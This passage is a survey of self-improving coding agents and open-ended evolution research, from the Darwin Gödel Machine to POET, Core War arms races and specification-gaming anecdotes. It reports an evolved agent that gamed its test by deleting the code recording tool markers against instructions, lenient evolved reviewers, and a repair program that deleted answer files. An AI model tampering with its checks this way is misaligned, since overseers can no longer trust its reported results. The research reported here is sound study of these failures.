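In the 2000s the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the Gödel machine, a program that rewrites its own code whenever it can prove that the change will help. Such proofs are practically impossible for real AI systems, so *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaced proof with testing.

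Their system starts with one coding agent. It consists of a language model and a Python program that gives the model its instructions, a command line and a file editor. The system then repeats four steps.

1. It picks a parent from an archive of agents. Agents with high scores and few offspring are the most likely choices, but every agent has some chance.
2. The parent examines records of its own attempts at test problems and proposes a new feature.
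3. It adds the feature to a copy of its own code, which becomes a new agent.
4. The system tests the new agent on coding problems. It adds the agent to the archive if the agent can still edit code, and otherwise discards it.

The language model stays the same throughout. Agents also can't change how the archive works or how the system picks parents.

After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of a sample of SWE-bench, a collection of real software problems, while the original agent solved 20%. In a separate run on Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7% on the full benchmark. The agents had learned to edit part of a file instead of replacing all of it, make several attempts at a problem, and have a model choose the best one.

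Zhang and colleagues also removed parts of the system to see which ones mattered:

| Version | SWE-bench sample | Polyglot sample |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Only the best agent becomes a parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| The original agent writes every change | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| No archive, only the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

Most of the improvement did not require agents to get better at improving agents. On SWE-bench, the score rose by 19 points when the original agent wrote every change, and by 30 when later agents could write them. The archive made a bigger difference than letting later agents write the changes, probably because a system that keeps only the latest agent can't easily recover from a bad change.

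The 11-point gain does not settle whether an evolving editor is better than a fixed one, because the fixed editor was the simple agent that started the run. Clune and colleagues compared evolving mutation rates with the best of 15 fixed rates. A comparable test here would take the best agent from a finished run and have it write every change in a new run.

The improvements carried over to other models unevenly. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the original agent scored 19.0% on SWE-bench and the evolved one scored 59.5%. But with two other models, the agent evolved on Polyglot scored only about one percentage point higher than the original. Some of its improvements were probably specific to the model it had evolved with.

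In another experiment, an agent gamed its test. The model sometimes wrote out the results of tools it had never run, and Zhang and colleagues had the system try to fix this. The program added special markers to its records whenever it ran a tool. If the markers appeared in the model's own text, the scoring code counted this as a faked result. One agent got a perfect score of 2.0 after only two modifications in its lineage by removing the code that recorded the markers, despite instructions not to change them. The model could still invent results, but the scoring code no longer detected them. Another lineage reached 1.67 by actually reducing the problem.

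The agents could not see the scoring code in this experiment. Gaming was more common when they could.

### Evaluators that evolve too

The Darwin Gödel Machine uses a fixed test, which agents can eventually outgrow or learn to exploit. For tasks such as writing scientific papers, no automatic test exists. *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) therefore lets evaluators evolve together with the agents they judge.

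The search runs in stages called epochs. During each epoch, one fixed evaluator scores the agents' work. Meanwhile, new evaluators compete on examples with known answers, such as papers that human reviewers accepted or rejected. If one beats the current evaluator, it takes over at the end of the epoch, and the system deletes every score that depended on the old one. Agents can change almost all the code, including the part that makes the changes, but they can't alter the software that runs the search and calculates scores.

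On DeepSWE, a set of long software engineering tasks, the best agent solved 23 of the 28 tasks reserved for the final test (82.1%), while the best agent from a similar search with a fixed evaluator solved 21 (75.0%). On Polyglot, the scores were 119 and 116 of 166 tasks (71.7% and 69.9%). The differences are only two and three tasks, so these results are consistent with a small advantage but don't establish one.

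The difference was larger for scientific papers, which were judged by four automated reviewers and no human experts. On average, the reviewers accepted 40.5% of the papers by the best evolved writer and 21.8% of those by the writer from the fixed-evaluator search. One reviewer came from the new system, but the other three also accepted more of the evolved writer's papers.

Iacob and colleagues report no agent tampering with its test, but they do report evaluators that were too lenient. When they kept the same reviewer throughout a run, it eventually accepted all 75 of the writer's papers in the set used to guide the search. The papers may have improved, but automated reviewers can also favour machine-written work. The reviewer from the fixed-evaluator search accepted AI-generated papers 1.42 to 1.91 times as often as human ones.

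To counter this, the researchers rewarded new reviewers for rejecting AI-generated papers that the previous reviewer had accepted. The resulting reviewer accepted human and AI-generated papers at similar rates. It agreed with the known decisions on human papers 80% of the time, compared with 88% for the reviewer from the fixed-evaluator search. The similar acceptance rates don't prove that the reviewer was fair, because the reward for rejecting AI-generated papers did not depend on their quality.

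Evolved code reviewers had similar problems. Six of them accepted between 82% and 100% of the program changes that failed DeepSWE's tests. Their successor accepted only 21% of the failing changes, but it also rejected about two thirds of the changes that passed. The system produced its best coding agent before this stricter reviewer replaced the others, so the reviewers' verdicts probably contributed little to that agent's success.

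### Where the boundary blurs

The methods differ in what changes, where the changes come from, how the system tests them and what the next generation inherits:

| Method | What changes | Source of the change | Test | What offspring inherit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-fifth rule | One step size for the whole search | A rule written by a person | Share of recent mutations that were improvements | The solution only |
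| Schwefel's method | Each agent's solution and step size | Random draws | Score of the resulting solution | Both |
| Evolving rates in Avida | Each organism's program and mutation rate | Random errors in copying | Competition to reproduce | Both |
| Hinton and Nowlan's model | An individual's connections | Random guesses during its life | Whether all 20 are right | The original genes, without anything learned |
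| Darwin Gödel Machine | An agent's code and tools | A language model that examines test records | A fixed benchmark | The changed code |
| Red Queen Gödel Machine | Code of agents, evaluators and the program that edits them | A language model that examines test records | Benchmarks and evaluators that can themselves change | The changed code |

Self-adaptation and self-improvement differ most clearly in where changes come from. Schwefel's method changes step sizes at random and relies on selection alone to keep the good ones. An agent in the Darwin Gödel Machine analyzes its failures and chooses a change intended to improve its performance.

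The Darwin Gödel Machine still partly fits the definition of self-adaptation, because agents inherit their parents' editing tools as part of their code, and these tools affect what changes they can make to it. Like a step size in the genome, a good editing tool can spread with the successful agents it helps produce. The agents' changes are deliberate but unreliable. Only 51% of the new agents in the SWE-bench run could still edit code at a basic level, so selection had to remove the rest.

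The "self" in self-improvement also applies only loosely here, because the parent changes a copy and stays in the archive unchanged. The process looks more like reproduction than like one agent getting better. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes systems that do change while they run. Gödel Agent alters its own program in memory, and Live-SWE-Agent creates new tools while it works on a software problem. Creating tools this way resembles learning within a lifetime if the system discards them afterwards, but if it saves them for later agents, those agents inherit them.

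Systems that use a language model as a mutation operator are another borderline case. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) distinguishes systems such as Evolution through Large Models, in which the procedure for making improvements stays fixed, from Gödel Agent and Hyperagents, which can edit that procedure. The Darwin Gödel Machine falls between them, because its agents can rewrite their editing tools but not the rules for choosing parents. People also decide what counts as success for Gödel Agent and the Darwin Gödel Machine, through a benchmark or a set of examples with known answers.

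Self-improving agents can run into the same conflict between short-term and long-term success that kept mutation rates too low in Avida. A change may raise an agent's score today but make it a worse starting point for later changes. The Huxley-Gödel Machine, a successor to the Darwin Gödel Machine, therefore chooses parents by the combined results of an agent and all its descendants. The Red Queen Gödel Machine uses the same method. An agent with a mediocre score can remain a likely parent if its descendants do well, but the system must first produce and test some of those descendants.

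## What keeps evolution producing new strategies

Selecting only for present success can discard the candidates whose descendants would have done best. In Avida this kept mutation rates too low, and it can also halt a search entirely. Some remedies reward agents for behaving differently from earlier ones. Others let the environment or the agents' rivals evolve too, so that the population keeps facing new problems.

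### Why searches stall

*Abandoning Objectives* (Lehman and Stanley, 2011) compares a misleading fitness function to a finger trap, a woven tube that tightens when the wearer pulls. To get free, the wearer must first push their fingers together, which a score based on the distance between the fingers would penalise. Lehman and Stanley call problems like this deceptive.

Suppose a simulated robot scores points for ending up close to the exit of a maze, and one dead end runs up to the exit's outer wall. Robots that enter the dead end score well. Their descendants stay there, because every way out leads away from the exit at first. Robots that start down the correct but roundabout corridor score worse and leave no descendants. An experimenter can avoid this by rewarding easier tasks along the way, as Lenski and colleagues did with simple logic functions in Avida. But the experimenter has to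 know in advance which tasks lead to the goal.

Evolution can also stall in worlds without an explicit fitness function. If the surroundings never change, a population can run out of new problems. In *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)*, Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2019) also describe searches in which agents stop improving while they still perform poorly, even though solvable problems remain.

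Evolving rivals can supply new problems, but such arms races often break down. According to Lehman and Stanley, the two sides may settle into a mediocre standoff or cycle through the same few strategies. One side may also get so far ahead that the other loses every contest, so selection can no longer tell the losing side's better members from its worse ones.

### Measuring whether new things keep appearing

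Mutation constantly produces new genomes, but most soon die out, so the number of new genomes is a poor measure of whether evolution is still innovating. In *The MODES Toolbox*, Dolson, Vostinar and colleagues (2019) therefore count only genomes whose lineages persist. Their method labels every organism at one point in time, and offspring inherit the labels. After a fixed number of generations, it excludes from the count any of the original organisms that have no living descendants.

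Without selection, chance alone eventually makes one individual the ancestor of the whole population. In a well-mixed population of N asexual organisms, this takes a median of 2N generations, or 7,200 generations for 3,600 organisms. Selection shortens this considerably, so a waiting time shorter than 2N generations can still filter out most of the noise.

The computer then removes the parts of each genome that do nothing. It replaces one instruction at a time with a blank and keeps the instruction only if the organism does worse without it. From what remains, it calculates four quantities:

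- Change is the number of genomes that were not present at the previous time point.
- Novelty is the number that have never been present before.
- Complexity is the number of useful instructions in the most complex genome.
- Ecology is the Shannon entropy, −Σ p log₂ p, where p is each genome's share of the total. It is higher when there are more types and when their shares are more equal.

For example, suppose genomes A, B and C have 12, 15 and 20 useful instructions:

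| Time point | Lasting genomes and their shares | Change | Novelty | Complexity | Ecology (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A 100% | – | – | 12 | 0 |
| 2 | A 50%, B 50% | 1 | 1 | 15 | 1 |
| 3 | B 90%, C 10% | 1 | 1 | 20 | 0.47 |
| 4 | A 50%, C 50% | 1 | 0 | 20 | 1 |

At the fourth time point, strategy A has returned, so the population is still changing but has produced nothing new. A cycling arms race would continue this way indefinitely.

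The complexity measure is crude. If two instructions can each do the other's job, blanking either one alone has no effect, so the measure counts neither. A fragile genome can therefore appear more complex than a robust one that does the same things.

Older methods, called evolutionary activity statistics, measure how long genes or genomes last compared with a "shadow" run in which random choice replaces selection. Researchers use them to classify systems as having no, bounded or unbounded activity. Dolson and colleagues point out that a single type that stays in the population unchanged can make average activity grow forever, because lasting counts as success. Researchers now use the median instead, which reduces the problem but doesn't remove it.

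These statistics classed Geb, an artificial grid world populated by agents with neural networks, as unbounded. Its designer, Alastair Channon, acknowledged at a workshop summarised by Taylor and colleagues that the agents' behaviour became harder and harder to observe as the runs went on. He also noted that a dull system could easily keep producing new adaptive traits. If selection just favours longer bit strings, every longer string is a new adaptation.

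### Novelty search

Novelty search ignores the goal and rewards agents only for doing something new. The experimenter chooses in advance how to describe behaviour, for instance by the point where a robot stops in a maze.

1. The computer runs every agent and records its behaviour.
2. It compares this behaviour with an archive of earlier behaviours. An agent's novelty is its average distance from the k most similar ones.
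3. It copies and mutates the agents with the highest novelty.
4. It adds new behaviours to the archive and starts again.

Suppose k is 2 and earlier robots stopped at (0, 0), (1, 0) and (5, 5). A robot that stops at (1, 1) is 1 and 1.41 units from its nearest neighbours, so its novelty is 1.21. One that stops at (5, 0) is 4 and 5 units from its nearest neighbours, so its novelty is 4.5. The second robot becomes a parent even if the first is closer to the exit.

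Novelty search doesn't get stuck in dead ends, because a place stops being novel once robots have reached it. In Lehman and Stanley's deceptive maze, it found the exit in significantly fewer evaluations than a search that rewarded robots for getting close to the exit. It also evolved two-legged robots that walked significantly farther than those selected for walking far.

Lehman and Stanley argue that the search should also lead to more complex behaviour, because the number of simple behaviours is limited. But this depends on how the experimenter describes behaviour. If the experimenter records only where each robot stops in a walled maze, the robots eventually cover the whole floor, and nothing they do after that counts as new, however sophisticated.

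The other drawback of selecting only for novelty is that it ignores how well a behaviour works. A robot that falls over is as likely to be chosen as a parent as one that walks, if both behaviours are equally new. In a large space of possible behaviours, the search may spend most of its time on useless ones.

### MAP-Elites

MAP-Elites keeps the pressure to perform but restricts competition to agents that behave alike. *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites* (2015) introduced it as a simpler alternative to earlier methods that combined novelty with local competition. The experimenter chooses a few features of behaviour, such as a robot's speed and height, and divides their possible values into a grid. Each cell holds the best agent found so far with that combination. *Data-Efficient Exploration, Optimization, and Modeling of Diverse Designs through Surrogate-Assisted Illumination* (2017)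 gives the loop:

1. Pick a random agent from the grid and mutate a copy of it.
2. Run the copy, and record its score and its features.
3. Put it in the cell that matches its features if that cell is empty or holds an agent with a lower score.
4. Go back to step 1.

A slow, tall walker doesn't compete with a fast, short one, so it can survive with a mediocre score and later produce a descendant that does well in a different cell.

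MAP-Elites takes a lot of computing time. Mouret (2018), in *Discovering the Elite Hypervolume by Leveraging Interspecies Correlation*, says that it needs many evaluations to fill its grid. The number of cells grows quickly with the number of features. At ten levels per feature, two features give 100 cells and six give a million. Mouret's remedy assumes that the best agents in different cells probably share many genes, so the search can concentrate on a small part of the space of genomes.

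A fixed grid also limits novelty. Once agents have filled every cell, they can only get better at kinds of behaviour the experimenter has already listed.

### A minimum requirement: Chromaria

An experimenter can also drop the ranking and ask only that every agent meet some minimum before it reproduces. Soros and Stanley (2014), in *Identifying Necessary Conditions for Open-Ended Evolution*, propose this as one of four conditions that any open-ended world must satisfy:

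1. Individuals must do something nontrivial before they can reproduce.
2. New individuals must create new ways of meeting this requirement.
3. Individuals must decide for themselves where and how they interact with the world.
4. Nothing in the genetic system may limit how large or complex they can become.

Organisms on Earth must survive long enough to reproduce. Evolution can continue because new organisms create new ways for others to meet this requirement. Giraffes, for example, could not have evolved before there were trees, and the parasites in Tierra made it possible for hyper-parasites to evolve.

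Soros and Stanley built a world called Chromaria to test the theory. Its creatures are coloured shapes that move across a flat surface with coloured borders, and each must "plant" itself somewhere that matches its own colours. A queue holds up to 100 parents.

1. The next parent in the queue has one mutated offspring, which starts at the centre of the world.
2. The offspring has 200 time steps to find a place and plant itself. It gets a single attempt, which succeeds if its mix of colours differs by at most 12.5% from the mix it senses there.
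3. If it succeeds, it joins the queue, and the oldest parent leaves if the queue is full. Its body stays in the world permanently.
4. If it fails, the computer deletes it.

Every creature in the queue gets its turn, so a creature that plants itself quickly has no advantage over one that barely manages it. At first only the borders have suitable colours. But each planted body adds its own colours to the world, and later creatures can plant themselves on top of it.

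To test the second condition, Soros and Stanley made planted creatures invisible to others in the control runs. They did five normal and five control runs in each of two worlds with different border colours, stopping after 50,000 reproductions. Creatures spread to new places and colours in every normal run but in none of the control runs. The variance of their paths in the normal runs was 3.4 times that in the control runs in one world, and 2.5 times in the other.

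This is good evidence that creatures made opportunities for each other, but weaker evidence of open-endedness, because the variance measures how widely behaviour spread during a run and would be high even if nothing new appeared near the end. The normal runs in one world also tended towards the same final pattern, a ring of mostly black creatures around the centre. According to Dolson and colleagues, Soros later also removed the first and third conditions and found strong evidence that Chromaria needs all three for change and novelty.

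A minimum requirement gives creatures no incentive to exceed it. Random creatures also almost never meet it, so Soros and Stanley first had to use novelty search to find a successful planter. A requirement that is too easy produces trivial results, while one that is too hard leaves few surviving lineages to explore anything. *How the Strictness of the Minimal Criterion Impacts Open-Ended Evolution* (Soros, Cheney and Stanley, 2016) treats strictness as a setting that affects the speed of evolution.

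### Evolving agents and environments together

In Chromaria, the world changes only as a by-product of planting. Jonathan Brant and Kenneth Stanley instead evolved two populations, one of mazes and one of maze solvers. A solver may reproduce if it can solve at least one maze, and a maze may reproduce if at least one solver can solve it. The mazes became more complex, and the solvers evolved to solve them.

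Wang and colleagues point out two weaknesses in that method. A solver that gets through a maze gains nothing by doing it faster. And if a new maze is slightly too hard for all current solvers, the computer deletes it, even if one of them could have learned to solve it with a little practice.

POET evolves obstacle courses with gaps, stumps and rough ground. Each course has its own two-legged walker, controlled by a neural network that is trained on that course.

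1. POET starts with easy ground and a single walker.
2. It makes new courses by altering existing ones. It keeps those that look hard enough to challenge the current walkers but easy enough for one of them to learn.
3. It trains each walker on its own course, using an evolution strategy that adjusts the network's weights.
4. From time to time, it tries walkers on each other's courses. If a visitor does better than the resident or improves faster than it, a copy of the visitor takes over.
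5. It goes back to step 2.

A single run produced many different courses and walkers that could handle them. When Wang and colleagues trained new walkers directly on some of the hardest courses, the walkers failed. They also failed when trained on gradually harder versions leading up to the same course. Transferring walkers between courses was essential. A walker may need to learn something on a course that looks unrelated to the one it finally masters, and nobody can tell beforehand which course it will need.

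POET therefore requires courses to stay challenging and walkers to improve. This adds computation, because every course needs its own training run, and trying each of 20 walkers on every other course takes 380 tests. Wang and colleagues say that the process continues only as long as the space of environments and the available computation allow. A course made of gaps, stumps and rough ground can get harder, but it will never contain a door or another walker. A successor paper, *Enhanced POET* (2020), says that the original still had difficulty balancing creativity with optimisation.

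### Arms races in Core War

*Digital Red Queen* (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, January 2026) uses rivals instead of terrain. It studies a simple version of "Red Queen dynamics" in Core War, the programming game that inspired the predecessor of Tierra. Biologists named these dynamics after the Red Queen in *Through the Looking-Glass*, who has to run to stay in the same place, and use the term for continual adaptation forced by rivals that are also adapting.

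In Core War, programs called warriors fight inside a simulated computer. Its memory is a ring of typically 8,000 cells, each containing one instruction. The computer puts the warriors at random places and runs them in turn, one instruction at a time. Any warrior can overwrite any cell, including another warrior's code. The DAT instruction stops any process that executes it, so a warrior can kill a rival by writing DATs where the rival is about to run. A warrior can protect itself by starting many processes, because it stays alive until all of them have stopped. Human players have developed warriors that bomb the memory with DATs, copy themselves to new places, or scan for enemies before they strike.

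Kumar and colleagues score a warrior by how long it survives and how few others survive with it. In a battle with N warriors and T time steps, the computer hands out N/T points at every step and divides them equally among the warriors still alive:

Fitness of warrior i = Σ (N/T) × Aᵢ / (number of warriors alive)

The sum runs over all time steps, and Aᵢ is 1 while warrior i is alive and 0 afterwards. Suppose three warriors fight for 100 steps, one dies after step 20, and another dies after step 50. There are 0.03 points to share at each step:

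| Warrior | Steps 1–20 | Steps 21–50 | Steps 51–100 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survives to the end | 0.20 | 0.45 | 1.50 | 2.15 |
| Dies after step 50 | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0 | 0.65 |
| Dies after step 20 | 0.20 | 0 | 0 | 0.20 |

If all three had survived, each would have scored 1. A warrior can score higher only by outliving others, so the formula rewards killing rivals as well as staying alive. The formula is still an explicit fitness function, even though it measures survival, and warriors do not produce their own offspring as Tierra's organisms do.

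#### Specialists

In the first experiment, Kumar and colleagues evolved one warrior against each of 294 human-written warriors. A language model, GPT-4.1 mini, wrote and mutated the programs. They searched with MAP-Elites, using a grid based on how many processes a warrior starts and how much memory it covers. Each search lasted 1,000 iterations.

Together, the evolved specialists defeated 89.1% of the human warriors and defeated or tied 96.3%. A warrior that the model wrote in a single attempt defeated 1.7% on average, and the best set of eight such warriors defeated 22.1% between them. The comparison somewhat exaggerates the effect of evolution, because there were 294 specialists but only eight warriors in the other set, and each specialist had trained against one of the opponents in the test.

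On average, a single specialist could defeat or tie only 27.9% of the human warriors. Most specialists had learned to exploit one opponent. Evolution against a fixed rival was thus very good at finding strategies to survive that rival, but much less good at finding general ones.

#### A growing set of opponents

The full method adds opponents as it goes.

1. It starts with one warrior.
2. It evolves a new warrior to do well in a battle against all the previous champions at once.
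3. The best result becomes the next champion. Earlier champions stay as they are.
4. It goes back to step 2.

Kumar and colleagues ran this 96 times, each time starting from a different human warrior, and tested the champions one on one against 317 human warriors. Champions from later rounds were more general, meaning they defeated or tied a larger share of these opponents. One warrior shown in the paper defeats or ties 84.5% of them.

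The researchers also varied how many earlier champions a new warrior had to face. When new warriors faced only the latest champion, evolution often went in circles, with A defeating B, B defeating C, and C defeating A. Facing the last ten reduced these cycles by 77%. A strategy that works only against the latest champion does poorly when nine older ones are in the same battle.

Keeping a variety of warriors during each search also improved the results. When the researchers replaced the MAP-Elites grid with a single cell, so that all warriors competed for one place, results got significantly worse, especially in later rounds.

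As the set grows, battles get larger and each new champion makes up a smaller share of the opposition. The problem therefore changes less with each round, which makes the method more stable but weakens the pressure it is named after.

### Does convergence count against open-endedness?

The 96 runs started from different warriors, but the warriors they produced came to behave more alike. Kumar and colleagues describe a warrior's behaviour by its scores against each of the 317 human opponents, and these scores varied less between runs as the rounds went on. The variation in source code between runs, which they measured with a language model that turns text into lists of numbers, stayed about the same. The researchers compare this pattern to the separate evolution of eyes in insects and mammals.

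As the comparison with eyes suggests, evolution can be open-ended even when separate runs converge on the same strategies. Life on Earth has arrived at similar solutions many times and has still kept producing new ones. Every run could likewise find the same good general strategy and then go on to find others.

Some of the convergence may also come from how Kumar and colleagues measure behaviour. Two warriors that quickly destroy all 317 opponents would have nearly identical lists of scores, even if they used different tactics. As champions get better, their lists may therefore become more similar even if their tactics don't. The scores also can't reflect a tactic that matters only against evolved rivals.

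Behaviour changed more and more slowly within each run. This is a stronger reason for doubt, because evolution that keeps producing new kinds of behaviour should not slow down. But Kumar and colleagues expected some slowing because the set of opponents changes less in later rounds, so the slowdown may come from their method and not from Core War. The convergence between runs was also weak. It appeared only in statistics over many runs, and according to the researchers' fitted curve, full convergence would take an exponentially large number of rounds.

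Digital Red Queen therefore leaves open whether evolution can keep producing new strategies. It shows that evolving against a succession of rivals can produce more robust survival strategies than evolving against a single rival. A fairer test of open-endedness would let old champions continue to evolve, which Kumar and colleagues suggest as future work.

### Taking the score away

In Chromaria and in Brant and Stanley's maze experiment, agents only have to meet a minimum requirement, but the other methods all rank agents in some way. In July 2026, Sharma reported in *Genesis* on experiments that tested what happens when the ranking disappears. The first experiment consisted of twelve runs of 10,000 generations, probably the same twelve as in *Evolving Self-Organising Agents Without Fitness*. Seven of the runs stayed active after the system phased out its score.

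Sharma counts a run as active if at least a tenth of the changes to genomes typically last for more than 500 generations. By this standard, Genesis did better than random search, novelty search, MAP-Elites and a version with fixed constraints. But in every successful run, the agents' complexity levelled off even as evolution kept replacing genes. It settled between 140 and 155 on a scale based on how far a description of the agents can be compressed.

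"Without fitness" also needs qualification. Survivors have to stay within physical limits, but the system also compares them on three measures Sharma chose: energy efficiency, resource acquisition and stable interactions. An agent loses out if another is at least as good on all three and better on one. The system adjusts how harsh conditions are to keep 70–90% of the population viable. When novelty falls too low, it cuts back dominant lineages and brings back old genomes from an archive. Without either of these two mechanisms, more than 90% of runs failed, compared with 42% when both were present. Much of the activity therefore depended on mechanisms that actively prevent stagnation.

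Sharma next tested whether agents could get past the plateau by altering their surroundings, as beavers do when they build dams. Agents could release a chemical that stayed in the environment longer than an agent's lifetime. In the sham version, agents used the same energy trying to release the chemical, but no chemical appeared. This separates the effect of a changed environment from the effect of using the energy. Each version had ten runs of 50,000 generations.

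The chemical built up as intended in the real runs, but it made no measurable difference to the agents. The complexity of their actions averaged 0.068 in both groups, and the complexity of their evolved traits was zero in both. Ten runs per group could easily miss a small effect. The zeros are a bigger problem, because an experiment in which agents' traits develop no measurable complexity is poorly suited to finding what would increase it. The result shows that these agents ignored the chemical, but it is weak evidence about agents that could have used it.

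A third experiment protected new types of agent from immediate competition. In two early runs of 500 generations, the real and sham versions did begin to differ in genome size and number of species. Sharma treats these runs only as a reason to run a larger study.

### Evolving objectives

The plateau in Genesis could mean that a fixed world limits what can evolve in it. POET avoids a fixed world by evolving obstacle courses. *Habitats* (Bolouri, Mehenni and Toyama, 2026) evolves the agents' objectives instead. In this system, which Google DeepMind released in November 2026, each member of the population pairs a short program that rewards certain behaviour with an agent trained to earn that reward.

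1. The system trains an agent for each new reward program.
2. It tests every agent under every reward program.
3. A pair survives only if its own agent earns more under its reward program than any other agent in the population, and more than one that acts at random.
4. A language model looks at the results, chooses parents and describes what new objectives should encourage. A second model turns the descriptions into reward programs.
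5. The survivors and the new pairs form the next generation.

The third step can eliminate an objective when an agent trained for something else is better at it. In one run in a simulated card game, an agent trained on an arithmetic puzzle took over several other objectives in this way, and the population became less varied. The planning model then proposed more complicated puzzles, and variety recovered.

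At the end of the runs, behaviour was 1.8 times as diverse as in a version without the planning model, and 2.5 times as diverse as in a version that wrote each new reward from scratch. In one environment, a simulated running animal evolved a coordinated backward gallop under one objective, and crawled or jumped on the spot under others.

Diversity was measured with each method's own rewards, so these ratios don't compare the methods on a common scale. In a separate test that does, Bolouri and colleagues took 15 agents from each method's card-game runs and trained a controller to switch between them on ten new tasks. After 10,000 practice games, the controller that used Habitats agents did better than an agent trained from scratch for 20,000 games in 62% of comparisons. For the other two methods, the figures were 53% and 47%. With only three runs per method, the advantage is plausible but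 modest.

The novelty also depends on the language model. Of the three models tested in the card game, the strongest, Gemini 4 Argon, produced more than twice as much diversity as the weakest. A planning model can suggest objectives that random mutation would never reach, but its suggestions come from its training. The runs were also short, with 6 generations in the three movement environments and 15 in the card game. Bolouri and colleagues say that these limits rule out any claim of unbounded evolution.

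### Evolving worlds

*Evolving Many Worlds* (Berdica, Foerster and colleagues, 2026) evolves whole worlds of agents. Each world is a "Petri dish", a grid on which several small neural networks compete for territory. A network controls the cells it occupies, and at every step it proposes changes to them based on the neighbouring cells. Where networks meet, the outcome depends on how well one's attack matches the other's defence. A network whose share of a cell falls below 40% dies out there. Throughout, each network keeps learning to occupy more of the grid.

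Without intervention, such worlds tend to freeze, turn into noise or come under the control of one network, so Berdica and colleagues ran 30 worlds at once and selected among them. A world scores well if its history differs from those in an archive, using the same measure as novelty search, and if it differs visually from the other worlds, as measured with an image-recognition model. Every five rounds, mutated copies of high-scoring worlds replace the lowest-scoring quarter. Each copy inherits everything, including the state of the grid and what the networks have learned.

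Over 500 rounds, the worlds produced spirals, shapes that crawled like amoebas, and clusters that shot out groups of cells to settle elsewhere. The average score in three independent runs fell at first and then rose steadily. In worlds with seven networks, several networks coexisted in almost every frame. Worlds with the usual fixed settings turned into noise, while randomly chosen settings produced some regular cycles.

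The rising score does not prove that the worlds keep producing new patterns. The archive has a limited size and discards its oldest entries first, so a world can score points for repeating a pattern that the archive no longer holds, and the score could stay high while the worlds cycle through old patterns. The researchers' names for the patterns, such as "alien" and "pirate world", reflect what people noticed in the images, and Berdica and colleagues warn that the image model may also reflect human ideas of what looks different.

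Agents in these worlds only had to hold territory to survive. An outside selector removed the worlds where this led to stagnation. Genesis used its archive and adjustable constraints for a similar purpose. In both cases, competition for survival kept producing variety mainly because a separate mechanism penalised the lack of it.

### Has any system shown unlimited novelty?

No artificial system has shown unlimited novelty. Dolson and colleagues wrote in 2019 that researchers agreed they were not particularly close to a fully open-ended system, and the experiments of 2026 have not changed that. Genesis has never met its own criterion for open-ended growth, which is complexity that keeps rising. Evolution in Digital Red Queen slowed down. Habitats and the Petri dish worlds were still producing variety when they ended, but their runs were short, and the measures used can't distinguish unlimited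 novelty from novelty that would have run out later.

No finite run can show directly whether evolution would continue without limit. Dolson and colleagues recommend fitting mathematical curves to the data and checking whether the best one has an upper limit. Biologists have done this with *E. coli* bacteria that have evolved in a laboratory for more than 60,000 generations, and the best-fitting curve for their fitness has no limit. This is evidence of a trend, but fitness could still level off after the last measurement.

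Some idealised environments can be proved to be open-ended. Zhu and Van Roy (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Definition for Open-Ended Learning*, call an environment open-ended if an agent can keep improving its reward only by endlessly gathering useful information, and if at least one agent can gather it at a steady rate. A choice between eight slot machines is not open-ended, because identifying the best machine takes at most three bits of information, after which the agent can learn nothing more that would improve its reward.

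One environment that passes this test has an infinite row of switches, each with a hidden value drawn from a bell curve with mean −1 and standard deviation 1. The agent chooses which switches to turn on and receives the sum of their values, plus some noise. About 16% of the switches have a positive value, so an agent that finds more and more of them can keep increasing its reward forever.

This proves that endless useful learning is mathematically possible. It also shows how little the definition requires, because the agent only ever finds more good switches. Most people who study open-ended evolution want new kinds of organisms or behaviour, and nobody has a measure that reliably detects those.

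Real computers also have finite memory, so in principle every simulation must eventually run out of new states. At the workshop that Taylor and colleagues summarise, David Ackley argued that a finite system can't be open-ended if open-endedness means an endless series of major transitions, in which individuals combine into larger ones. Wolfgang Banzhaf replied, in effect, that novelty can still be unlimited for practical purposes, because each new level of organisation multiplies the number of possible combinations. Existing experiments are nowhere near such a limit, since even a short Avida genome has far more possible versions than any run could try.

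## Evolved strategies that defeat the experimenter's purpose

A candidate can pass an experimenter's test without doing what the experimenter wanted. Lehman and colleagues collected 32 first-hand accounts of surprising results in evolutionary computing. Many involve a score that measured the wrong thing or a simulator fault that inflated scores.

### Scores that measured the wrong thing

In 1994 Karl Sims evolved simulated creatures made of connected blocks. He wanted them to walk or crawl, and selected them for their average speed along the ground over ten simulated seconds. The creatures evolved to be tall and rigid, and picked up speed by falling over. Some somersaulted to go farther. Sims fixed this by letting each creature settle before the measurement began.

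Peter Krcah wanted to evolve creatures that jump. He first scored each creature by the greatest height its centre of gravity reached. This usually produced creatures about 15 cm tall that jumped about 7 cm, but occasionally it produced a tall tower that never moved. Krcah then measured how far the block that had started lowest got from the ground, which ruled out towers that stood still. Some scores rose almost tenfold, which looked like a great success until Krcah watched the creatures. Each was a long pole with a few large blocks on top. It kicked off and fell head first, earning a high score because the foot of the pole swung high into the air.

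GenProg repairs faulty software by evolving it, selecting programs by the number of tests they pass. Researchers at MIT Lincoln Laboratory used it on a faulty sorting program and tested whether the output was in order. The evolved program always returned an empty list, which passed because it had nothing out of order. In another experiment, the score compared a program's output with correct answers stored in text files. After several generations, many programs suddenly had perfect scores, but the researchers inspected them and found they were still broken. One program had deleted the answer files, and the scoring code gave full marks to every program when the files were missing.

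### Faults in the simulator

In 1997 Robert Feldt evolved software to stop aircraft smoothly as they landed on a carrier. An aircraft hooks a cable attached to two drums, and the software controls the pressure on the drums. The score rewarded low mechanical stress on the aircraft, cable and pilot. Feldt expected the search to take many generations, but nearly perfect solutions appeared almost immediately, even for heavy bombers. He found no bug in the evolutionary algorithm and began to suspect the simulator. The evolved software was producing forces too large for the computer to store. These sometimes rolled over to zero, so an enormous force could get a perfect score.

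Nick Cheney and colleagues evolved soft robots to move across the ground. To save computing time, their simulator used longer time steps for robots with fewer cells. Robots evolved with only a few cells, and in one long step their lowest cells could sink into the ground before the simulator detected the contact and pushed them out. These pushes made the robots vibrate and drift quickly across the ground. To prevent this, the researchers raised the minimum robot size, shortened the time steps and increased the damping on contact.

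### Organisms that escaped a test

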